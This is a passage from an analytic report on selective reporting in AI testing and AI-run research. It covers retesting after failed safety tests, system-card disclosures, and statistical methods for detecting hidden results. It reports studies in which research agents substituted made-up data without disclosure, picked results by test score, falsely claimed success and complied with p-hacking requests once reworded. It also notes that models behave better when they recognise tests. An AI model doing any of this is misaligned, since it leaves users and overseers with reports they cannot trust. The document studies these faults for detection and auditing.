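A commenter on the post objected that real training ideas are likely to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer that keeps trying until a model passes will then always get one, but it will be aligned only 10% of the time. Starting again doesn't help if each new model inherits the same fault. MacDermott agrees that validation is useful only if some ideas work and others don't. He also accepts that validation achieves little with a poor test. If 1% of models are aligned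 and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

Developers look at validation results when they decide what to try next, so they can gradually fit their methods to the test even if they never train on it. MacDermott thinks this is a much smaller problem than training on the test directly. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers should use some measures in training and keep others out, because the measures left out determine how well they can still measure alignment.

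Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes training a model on prompts very similar to those in a test for blackmail. The blackmail rate fell significantly, but the model did no better on a separate alignment assessment held out of the training. Training on other material, including stories about AI systems behaving admirably, improved its alignment more widely. These are one company's results on its own models, but they show that a held-out test can distinguish between two changes that the original test would have scored as improvements.

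### When a retest is good evidence

A retest is more convincing if the developer found the cause of the failure before making the change. Suppose an engineer thinks a model obeyed a harmful request because some of its training data was mislabelled. She can predict that if she corrects the labels, the model should refuse both that request and similar ones she has not yet tried, and that the failure should return if she restores the old labels. If she just tried changes until the model passed on the sixth, she has no particular reason to expect it to behave well on requests outside the test.

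Fresh tests help even when nobody knows the cause. In the example with up to ten attempts, 6.7% of the passing models were unsafe. If the developer then gives those models a new test with the same error rates but without the first test's blind spots, about 0.8% of the models that pass both are unsafe. For this to work, the people altering the model must not have seen the new test. If a model fails a held-back test and the developer alters the model in response, that test has become part of the repair process, and the developer needs another one for the retest.

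The third requirement is a record of every attempt, including failed ones, and of what the developer changed after each. It should cover informal trials too, since a team that tries a test privately nine times before the official run has made ten attempts. The developer can also preregister how many attempts it will allow.

### What system cards disclose about changes after failed tests

System cards from 2026 disclose some of this. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said in its November card for these two models that their resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, had got worse during development. It then "adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests". Readers learn of the problem and roughly how OpenAI responded, but they would also need to know how many adjustments it tried, and whether it checked the last one with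 prompts it had not used to make the others.

In the same card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. An unsafe model is more likely to pass a test if it behaves better when it recognises one. In the retesting example, raising an unsafe model's probability of passing a test from 0.1 to 0.3 would increase the unsafe share after a single attempt from 1.2% to 3.4%. After up to ten attempts, the share would be 9.7%, almost as high as before any testing. OpenAI said that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time and therefore interprets similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened.

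Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes dangerous-capability tests on two partly trained versions of the model as well as the final one. Testing during training can reveal a problem while it is still easy to fix, but it also gives the developer more chances to adjust the model to the tests. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also disclosed that it had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

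A retest can also span two models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 is an altered GPT-6.1, the earlier model's results are part of its test history. Those results matter less if OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 separately, though the two models could still share a fault. Similarly, Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview generally, and said it would use its findings on that model to inform the release of later Claude models and their safeguards. Developers should learn from earlier models, but the next model then faces tests whose earlier results may have influenced its design.

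A short entry in the system card for each failed test would let readers judge the later pass. For example, the developer might report that a model failed 12 of 200 runs in May, that engineers traced the failures to one set of training examples and replaced it, and that the second altered version failed none of 200 new runs that the engineers had not seen. The developer could report this without publishing the test questions or the details of a dangerous failure.

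## Selection when AI agents run and report the research

When people run the experiments, each new variant a developer tries for a better score or a pass takes staff time. An AI agent can write the code, run it, change something and try again dozens of times in an afternoon. A scoring rule determines which attempts go forward, and the person who asked for the work often reads only a summary of the selected attempt. Selection can then happen even if no employee is worried about a performance review.

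Some tools select results by design. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes autoresearch, a program in which an agent proposes a change to some code, trains a model briefly, and keeps the change only if the score improves. This is a sensible way to improve code, but the final score is probably too high because it is the best of many.

The same happens in data analysis. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving the coding agent Claude Code data on 100 people and asking for interesting patterns. It compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest statistically significant result, that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities. The *p-value* was 0.019, which means that a pattern at least this strong would turn up by chance 1.9% of the time if the two were unrelated. But the data had ten variables, which make 45 pairs. If none were related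 and the tests were independent, there would be a 58% chance of at least one p-value that low. The agent said it had compared every pair, so a careful reader could allow for this, but copying only the result onto a slide would hide the selection.

*P-hacking* is trying different analyses until one is statistically significant, which usually means a p-value below 0.05. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 20% of the 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 had adopted coding agents.

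### Four faults in two AI research systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from the plan to the finished paper. Agent Laboratory assists human researchers, while The AI Scientist v2 can work without them. Both used models that are now outdated, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. The experiments are still useful because each one isolates a single fault.

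The systems had to build programs that sorted rows of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". Luo and colleagues invented the task so that the systems could not have seen the answers in their training data.

The researchers first checked whether the systems chose easy datasets. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, whose names gave no clue to their difficulty. It could see the best previous score on each, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time, compared with 18% when the researchers removed the previous scores.

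To test whether the systems looked at the test answers, the researchers randomly made 20% or 30% of those answers wrong. A program that had learned the true rule would score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest cheating. Neither system looked at the answers, but The AI Scientist v2 replaced the data with a smaller sample or made-up data in five of its 20 runs, and three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of its 20 runs, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed them.

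Luo and colleagues also found no evidence that the systems deliberately misused metrics. The researchers gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours, and altered the test data to lower one or the other. When the shape measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether it was higher or lower. When the colour measure came first, Agent Laboratory left it out in three of the ten runs where it was lower and in none of the ten where it was higher. This may hint at selection, but it could easily be chance. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both measures, and sometimes substituted others of its own.

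The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which attempt to report. Machine-learning researchers normally use a *validation set* to choose between methods, and keep a separate *test set* to measure the chosen method once at the end. If they choose by test score instead, the chosen method's score is partly luck. Luo and colleagues took five attempts from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each system made ten choices from each set of five.

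| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. The experiment doesn't show how much this selection inflates the scores in finished papers. Test and validation scores seldom disagree so sharply in real attempts, so the effect is probably smaller than in the table. The systems' designers could prevent this kind of selection by hiding the test scores until the system has made its choice.

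Shah presented the findings at a research integrity conference in May 2026. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, called the findings "worth taking seriously". Jeff Clune, a researcher behind The AI Scientist, said his team does not advocate publishing the system's output as it stands.

### Why an auditor needs the logs

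Luo and colleagues then used an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as an auditor to look for the faults. For each fault, it examined 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right about half the time. Given only the finished paper, the AI auditor was right 51% of the time. It flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, so its flags were almost worthless. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%, and it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones.

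When the fault was selection by test score, giving the auditor the logs and code raised the share of faulty projects it caught from 32% to 67%. A better auditor might get more out of the logs, but it can't recover a discarded run from a paper that doesn't mention it.

Even with the logs, the auditor raises many false alarms. If 10 in every 100 projects were faulty, it would flag about eight of the faulty ones and 27 of the sound ones, so a person would have to check each flag. The researchers also planted some of the faults by hand, and real faults may be harder to spot.

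An organisation that uses research agents should keep the instructions, code, data and scores for every attempt, including the failures, along with the rule used to select the best attempt. Software should record these automatically, because an agent's own account may be wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none of the claims passed verification.

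A larger project in 2026 followed 936 AI agents that published 936 studies over 12 weeks. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers missed when they had only the text. But the agents often retracted mistaken claims in public, and in their discussions they commonly acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones.

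*Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that agents in InnovationEval made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they knew they were doing this. Little of the improvement they claimed remained after the selection was removed. The paper adds that nobody has measured how much of agents' misreporting is selection and how much is fabrication.

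### What newer agents do when the user wants a result

Current agents often refuse a blunt request to p-hack, but rewording the request can get them to comply. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment in which Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. When the researchers described searching for such results as a way to report uncertainty, the agents complied and tried one statistical model after another. The estimates rose most in studies whose design left more choices open.

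Real users have used similar wording. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company whose staff use an agent to analyse A/B tests. One employee asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another asked for valid reasons to remove a date whose removal would make the result significant. In a number of sessions the agent complied, for instance by suggesting that the user drop unfavourable days. Even if a product change has no effect, checking four separate weeks gives a 19% chance that at least one will look significant. The company now audits completed sessions for such searches, but the paper does not give their frequency.

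An agent may report selectively without being asked for a particular result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, a short paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. They also told every agent, "Analyze it rigorously using your best statistical judgment." Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. They ran 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs on each of four questions, 160 in all.

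On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A gap of 0.008 remained when the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real link. The groups barely differed in the first round. Their estimates diverged as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next, and the gap widened again when the agents chose which model to report. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed similar gaps with GPT-5.4.

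Miao and colleagues note that earlier experiments found only modest shifts unless someone explicitly asked for p-hacking. The ten rounds may explain the difference, since an agent that makes one attempt has little to select from. The agents' choices during the search are evidence of bias, but the search itself isn't, because the researchers told them to search. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reported analyses, though it saw only a summary of each. Human experts checked 40 of the analyses, and a majority passed 31 of them. Each analysis cost about $1.68.

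An agent can also do the statistics properly and still draw a biased conclusion. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated an agent's choice of methods from its verdict on the hypothesis. They did 20 runs each of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on a similar immigration question. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*, reports that a prompt seeking confirmation raised the share of verdicts supporting the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, while the statistical analysis did not change. The agent left out the rule for turning the estimates into a verdict.

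Balani and Panda tested reporting on its own by giving a model finished statistics, so it had no alternative analyses to search through. They collected 480 reports, using four kinds of results and four prompts. With a neutral prompt, one report in 120 reached the wrong conclusion. When another prompt asked for the strongest evidence-based case that the findings mattered, all 30 reports on a study too small to be conclusive were wrong, mostly because they stated too confidently that there was no effect. Only five of the 480 reports made a result look better than it was.

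A prompt demanding brutal criticism did more damage, leading the model to cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 reports. A manager who wanted to dismiss a worrying safety result could get a persuasive case against it by asking for a tough review. The exact rates need some caution because an AI judge marked the reports. It labelled all 30 reports in this group as changed "only" in tone, which by the researchers' definition means their conclusions were right, even though it also marked 29 of them as casting doubt on a genuine effect.

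### People who adopt the agent's choices

An AI agent can influence research decisions even when a person makes them. Anthropic researchers gave 50 experienced analysts a version of Claude Code that secretly favoured one of two reasonable options for each of four decisions about method. The researchers picked the favoured option at random and told the agent to argue for it without misrepresenting the data. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without influence. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where the arguments came from.

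The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* notes that the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, so the 86% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. The effect on the analysts' final recommendations was also smaller. Still, a report in an analyst's own words can contain an agent's selection without her recognising it. A log of their conversation would help an auditor find it.

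### Telling three causes apart

An agent may report a welcome result because it selects for such results on its own, because the user asked for or hinted at that result, or because its training rewarded welcome reports. These causes need different remedies. Hiding test scores addresses selection in the agent's scoring step, but it doesn't stop a user from rewording her request until the agent agrees.

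To detect the agent's own selection, researchers can keep the prompt the same and change only the results the agent sees, as Luo and colleagues did by reversing test scores. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes replaying the agent on random parts of the data. Suppose the agent reports an analysis in 45 of the 50 replays where its result looks favourable, but in only 10 of the 50 where it doesn't. The agent is then probably choosing the analysis for its result. This would be hard with a human researcher, who would remember the earlier replays. The paper also warns that agents' own caution about p-hacking can't guarantee valid statistics.

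Researchers can measure the effect of the user's instructions by changing only the prompt and keeping the data and the model the same. Miao and colleagues did this, as did Balani and Panda, but neither experiment can show why the model responds to prompts as it does.

Training is a plausible reason for selective reporting by AI agents. Balani and Panda cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who attributed part of AI assistants' sycophancy, or tendency to agree with users, to training data in which people had preferred agreement to accuracy. Testing whether training also leads to selective reporting requires comparing versions of one model from different stages of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces sycophancy through these stages in open models such as OLMo 3. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with agents that analyse data, because sycophancy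 in general is not the same as selective reporting.

Researchers could separate all three causes by giving two versions of an agent many datasets with no real effect and counting how often each version reports a significant effect.

| Version of the model | Neutral request | User says which answer she hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on human ratings | 12% | 16% |
| After training on human ratings | 14% | 45% |

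A single planned test would give a significant result about 5% of the time, so the 12% suggests that the agent selects even without a hint or this training. The hint adds 4 percentage points before the training and 31 after it. In this example, training on human ratings has mainly made the agent more responsive to what the user wants. The log of an ordinary session would record the user's hint and the agent's attempts, but it couldn't show the effect of earlier training.

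## What can be detected from published results alone

Dropping results because of what they show changes the pattern of those that remain, so outsiders who can't read a company's logs can still look for signs of selection in a large enough set of published results. Scientists call this selection *publication bias*, which *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* defines as occurring when a study's chance of reaching the literature depends on its results. The definition covers every step after a study begins, not only an editor's decision.

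Most tests for publication bias need two numbers from each study. The *estimate* is the size of the effect the study found, and the *standard error* is how far luck typically moves that estimate. An estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero has a p-value below 0.05. A study's *power* is its chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real.

### Small studies with large effects

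A *funnel plot* shows each study's estimate against its standard error. Large studies cluster near the true effect and small ones scatter widely on both sides, so the points form a funnel. If researchers drop small studies with disappointing results, one side of the funnel has fewer points.

Suppose an AI tool saves workers two minutes per task. A large study with a standard error of half a minute needs an estimate of about one minute to reach significance, so it will nearly always do so. A small study with a standard error of two minutes needs an estimate of about 3.9 minutes. If journals publish only significant results, every published small study that finds a saving will report at least 3.9 minutes, almost double the true saving. Analysts can check for this pattern by plotting the published estimates against their standard errors and fitting a line. An upward slope means that studies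 with larger standard errors tend to report larger savings.

The slope can appear even when no results were hidden. For example, a small pilot might give each worker personal training, so the tool really does save more time there than in a large study. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) warns that such differences are a particular problem when studies vary in methods and participants. The test also needs studies of different sizes, so it can't work if every study in a field is small.

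### Counts around the cut-off

The *caliper test* needs only the published test statistics or p-values. An analyst counts the results just on each side of the 0.05 significance threshold. Because the threshold is arbitrary, chance alone should put about equal numbers on each side within a narrow band. If 30 of 40 results are just significant, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.1%.

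Narrow bands contain few results, but a wide band can produce a false alarm because studies with high power get more results on the significant side of the cut-off. If every study has 90% power and the band runs from 1.57 to 2.35 standard errors, about 62% of the results in it will be significant without any selection. The test can also miss selection when the published results lie far beyond the cut-off.

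The *p-curve*, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced in 2014, uses only significant results. If there is no real effect, significant p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so about 20% fall below 0.01. If there is a real effect and each study has 50% power, about 54% fall below 0.01 and about 7% fall between 0.04 and 0.05. A curve that is flat or rises towards 0.05 therefore suggests that the published results may be due to chance or p-hacking.

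A weak but real effect can also produce a nearly flat curve. With 10% power, about 28% of the significant results fall below 0.01, and ten published studies are too few to distinguish that from the 20% expected when there is no effect. Schimmack left the p-curve out of his comparison of bias tests because it can't show whether non-significant results are missing. If a company ran 40 studies of a real effect and published only the 20 that were significant, the p-curve would show no sign of the missing 20.

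### Too many successes

Another test compares the number of significant results with the number that the studies' power would predict. If ten independent studies each have 50% power, the chance that all ten are significant is 1 in 1,024. A reader who sees ten significant results out of ten should suspect that some nonsignificant results went unreported, or that the researchers kept adjusting their analyses until the results were significant.

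The power is hard to know. The *test of excess significance*, published by Ioannidis and Trikalinos in 2007, estimates it from the average published effect, which selection has already inflated. In this example, the average significant estimate would be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, when the true effect is only 1.96. An analyst who used that average would put the power at about 79% and the chance of ten successes at about 9%, so the test would not flag the results.

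False alarms are also possible. Ten studies that share the same participants tend to succeed or fail together, so ten successes are less surprising than the calculation implies. Choosing which studies to test can also cause a false alarm. Among 1,000 sets of ten honestly reported studies, each with 50% power, about one set will be all successes by luck. A critic who searches for that set and tests it has also made a selection error.

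An outsider could apply the same arithmetic to a system card. If she reran its public tests and the model passed each about 80% of the time, a developer who ran 20 tests once each and reported every result would have only about a 1% chance of reporting 20 passes. She would still have to rule out that the developer had used better prompts or different settings.

### Estimating what was left out

These tests can suggest that selection occurred, but readers also need to know how far to adjust a published result. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017 draft; published 2019) showed how to estimate the relative chance of publication for different results, and how to use those estimates to correct the published ones.

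Their simplest method compares original studies with repeats of the same design and size by other researchers. Without selection, across many such pairs, only the original should be significant as often as only the repeat. Suppose there are 30 pairs of each kind. If journals publish every significant original but only a tenth of the others, readers will see 30 pairs of the first kind and three of the second, a ratio that shows significant results were ten times as likely to be published.

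A second method uses only the published estimates and standard errors, so it needs no repeats. It assumes that the true effect is unrelated to study size. If so, estimates from small studies should differ from those of large ones only in being noisier, and any other difference is evidence of selection. If small studies do measure larger effects, as in the pilot with personal training, the method will produce false evidence of selection.

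The correction estimates the true effect that would typically produce the published result, given the selection. If significant results are ten times as likely to be published as other results, a published estimate of 2.1 standard errors shrinks to about 0.9. An estimate of 4 standard errors hardly changes, because a study with so large an effect would nearly always have been significant.

Applying the method to large replication projects in psychology and experimental economics suggested that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones. In research on minimum wages, studies finding a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as studies finding no significant effect. In research on deworming children, nonsignificant results seemed more likely to be published than significant ones, but the estimate was so uncertain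 that there may have been no selection.

Andrews and Kasy also caution against treating failed replications as proof of selection. If every study has 50% power, a replication of a significant result will fail half the time even without selection.

### How often the tests miss selection

A test that finds no selective reporting may have missed it. Schimmack measured how often tests miss it by simulating 5,184 combinations of effect sizes, numbers of studies and types of selection. No method's average detection rate across these combinations came close to 80%, the usual standard for adequate power.

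The two best methods were a *selection model*, which estimates how much less often non-significant results appear, and *z-curve*, which uses the significant results to predict how many non-significant ones there should be. The table gives the share of simulations in which each method detected selection. A "sharp" selection rule treats all non-significant results alike, while a "gradual" one varies with the study's power.

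| Significant results that are false positives | Selection rule | Selection model, 100 studies | Selection model, 1,000 studies | Z-curve, 100 studies | Z-curve, 1,000 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sharp | 77% | 95% | 43% | 83% |
| None | Gradual | 37% | 67% | 46% | 74% |
| 20% | Sharp | 38% | 58% | 11% | 41% |
| 20% | Gradual | 12% | 21% | 11% | 33% |

The selection model performs well when simulated data match its assumptions, but it can be badly wrong when they don't. In one simulation, the average true effect was zero, and Schimmack removed half of the non-significant results using a gradual rule. The model estimated that non-significant results were *more* likely to appear than significant ones. Its corrected average was 0.17, further from zero than the uncorrected average of 0.13.

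Schimmack recommends estimating a range for the amount of selection instead of asking only whether a test detects any. For example, if 100 studies have 50% power and half of the non-significant results disappear, the published success rate is 50 out of 75, or 67%, which is about 17 percentage points too high. On the data that misled the selection model, z-curve estimated an excess of 13 points, with a range from −5 to +20. That range includes zero, so it doesn't rule out honest reporting, but the excess could also be large. Schimmack helped develop z-curve, so independent tests would make its good performance more convincing.

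Even 100 studies is far more than most developers publish on any one question. These methods therefore work better on a whole field, such as research on AI and productivity, than on a single system card.

### How many hidden variants a lead could survive

A leaderboard score is an even harder case because each model has only one published number, and nobody can work out from it how many variants the developer tried. Yang and Chen instead calculate how many hidden variants there could have been before the model's lead over a rival stopped being good evidence.

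Their method starts by supposing that none of a developer's k variants is truly better than the rival. It then finds the probability that the luckiest would still lead by at least the published margin:

**pₖ = average over G of {1 − [Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))]ᵏ}**

Here m is the published lead, measured in standard deviations of one model's score, and ρ is the lowest correlation the analyst assumes between any two variants' scores. G is the luck shared by all the variants' leads. It is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1 + ρ − 2ρ_b, where ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. For a given G, the part in square brackets is the chance that one variant's lead stays below m. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k leads stay below m, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one reaches m.

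The answer is the largest number of variants for which this probability stays at or below 5%:

**k̄(ρ) = the largest k for which pₖ ≤ 0.05**

The *sensitivity curve* plots k̄ against the assumed correlation. It rises because a developer gains less by choosing among similar variants.

The top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six fixed tests, led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. A single variant no better than the rival would lead by that much about 0.45% of the time. With 11 such hidden variants, the chance that at least one would do so is at most about 5%, whatever their correlation, so the lead remains significant at the 5% level. If every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.56, the lead remains significant with up to 17. That limit falls to eight once Yang and Chen allow for uncertainty in the standard error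 and in the correlation with the rival.

With the same allowance, the lead would survive 27 variants only if the correlation were at least 0.85. Meta tested that many variants on another leaderboard. Yang and Chen measured the minimum correlation within comparable families of public models, and the highest of these minimums was 0.79. So the lead is good evidence if the developer tried a handful of variants, but probably not if it tried 27.

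Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers and found that 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for hidden variants. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors. The higher-ranked models may still have been better, but the scores were not enough to establish that. Of the three leads that had support, two lost it once Yang and Chen assumed 27 variants with a correlation of at least 0.56. The third fell outside the range where their formula works, though the simpler method of multiplying by the number of variants still supported it.

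Yang and Chen state several limits:

- The correlation between hidden variants is an assumption, and public models can't establish it for a private family.
- The developer must have fixed its set of variants in advance. The formula doesn't cover new variants that it designs after seeing earlier scores on the test.
- A lead that survives shows that at least one of the developer's variants is better than the rival, which need not be the one it submitted.
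- A lead that fails is no evidence that anyone tested variants in secret.

They suggest that leaderboards ask developers to report how many variants they tried and to provide a record of how they chose the set before seeing any results. Readers would then no longer have to guess k, the number of variants.

### Rerunning a published paper in many ways

When researchers publish their data and code, outsiders can check whether the result depends on one favourable analysis. A *multiverse analysis* repeats the analysis with every defensible combination of choices, such as which participants to exclude and how to measure the outcome. This used to take too much labour for most research teams. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had AI agents do it for $28 to $96 a paper, with a few hours of computing.

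In their method, one agent reproduces the published estimate and another lists alternative analysis choices. A third judges which choices are valid and picks the appropriate significance test before any agent sees a result. A fourth runs the approved combinations, and a fifth checks its code. This division keeps the results from influencing the choice of analyses.

Gao and Xiao ran 1,755 analyses when they applied the method to ten papers from a leading management journal. They counted how often the estimate had the same direction as the published result, and how often it was also significant. The table shows the main results of six papers.

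| Paper | Published direction | Published direction and significant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 3% |
| E | 22% | 0% |
| F | 100% | 67% |
| H | 77% | 0% |
| J | 93% | 47% |

Across the ten papers, effects usually kept their direction when reanalyzed but often lost statistical significance. Paper C studied a treatment given to whole areas but calculated its standard errors for smaller units. When the agents used whole areas instead, the p-value of the main result rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. Paper E's published result conflicted with most of the alternative analyses. The paper also claimed that leaving out some of the treated groups gave similar results, but when the agents did this, the effect fell almost to zero.

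Five of the ten papers made a claim about the soundness of their results that their own data did not support. In one paper, only the published sample, out of several tried, gave a significant result. The final version of another omitted a test that had appeared in an earlier public version, and the agents found no significant effect when they reran that test.

Gao and Xiao warn that such patterns do not establish selective reporting or intent. Authors may have good but unstated reasons for a choice, and referees or space limits may explain a missing test. A low score can also mean that a study had little power, in which case even an honestly reported result would often not be significant. A high score doesn't prove that a result is sound, either. In Paper J, 91 analyses supported the published result, but 90 of them also found an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

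The verdict can also depend on the AI model. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole process with GPT-5.6 Sol, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On Paper H, where none of the original analyses was significant, it chose a different significance test and found support in 38% of analyses. On another paper, it failed to suggest an important control, and support rose from 10% to 46%. Combining suggestions from several models should help, but models can miss the same things. In an earlier trial, all 150 agents used the same basic estimation method, and none used a method that 58% of human teams had chosen for similar questions.

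The ten papers were not a random sample, and nobody has measured the method's false-alarm rate. An analyst could apply it to METR's published data on programmers, but not to a typical system card, which omits the raw results.

### What developers leave out of their test reports

Many AI test reports lack the details needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* examined about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models, looking for a few basic settings, including the maximum answer length and the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure.

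Developers disclosed fewer of the basic settings behind their results than third parties did. For 180 pairings of a model with a test, the collection had results from both the developer and a third party. On average, the developers' entries gave 0.0% of the basic settings, and the third parties' entries gave only 16.6%. The comparison controls for the model and the test, but it covers only what the collection contains, and a developer may have stated a setting in a document that the collection's software failed to read.

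Outsiders can also compare results for the same model from different sources. This is rarely possible, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairings in the collection. Where several organisations had used the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Such a gap could arise because a developer published its best run or because the organisations used different temperatures. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without the settings.

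A checklist can reveal omissions that no statistical test would find. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked developers' reports against STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped to write. STREAM sets out what a developer should report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in spring 2025, before STREAM existed.

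For the test each report described best, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. The same seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. They gave no sample questions, no full account of how testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, and no clear statement of which results would have changed their conclusions. Without such a statement, a developer can decide what counts as a worrying result after seeing the scores.

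Some omissions changed what readers would conclude. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores on the same six tests and found that Gemini beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison isn't exact because the experts took a harder version of one test.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so this looks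 more like an unlucky choice than concealment.

Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the three companies for comment, but many of the judgements remain debatable. Three reports from 2025 are also weak evidence of current practice, and the researchers' impression was that reports were becoming more detailed. Their sample probably made the industry look better than it was at the time, because they picked companies that already published a lot. Other companies had released too little to compare.

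### Selection that leaves no trace

Even a perfect statistical test of published results can't show how many studies are missing overall. Suppose one company runs 200 studies, half of them significant, and publishes every significant result and a tenth of the rest. Another runs 400, also half significant, and publishes half of the significant results and a twentieth of the rest. Both publish 100 significant results and 10 others, but the first withholds 90 studies and the second withholds 290.

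| | Significant results published | Other results published | Studies unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 200 studies | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Company with 400 studies | 100 | 10 | 290 |

If the studies are otherwise alike, both companies' published results will have the same pattern. Andrews and Kasy's method would correctly find that both companies favour significant results by ten to one, but it couldn't show that the second company had left 200 more studies unpublished.

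The tests also cannot detect selection by subject. If a company stops all research on how its chatbot affects lonely users, its papers on coding will still have normal funnel plots and p-curves. The tests also cannot help when readers have only a single figure, such as the "0 of 16" in Anthropic's summary of its staff survey. Readers could not tell from that figure that five people had first answered differently.

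A checklist helps readers notice only missing items that they know to expect. They can notice that a report lacks human scores for a test it describes, but not that it omits a test they have never heard of. Multiverse analysis has a similar limit, because the agents can reanalyze only the data that researchers released. If researchers ran five experiments and released the data from one, the agents cannot analyze the other four.

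A study that nobody wrote up is the hardest to detect. Its estimate is missing from the funnel plot and its p-value from the count, and if the company dropped it because of its subject or cost, the remaining results may show no bias. Outsiders could learn that the study existed from a preregistration or a complete register of studies, but they would still need someone inside the company to tell them what it found.

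## Auditing internal records and giving outside reviewers access

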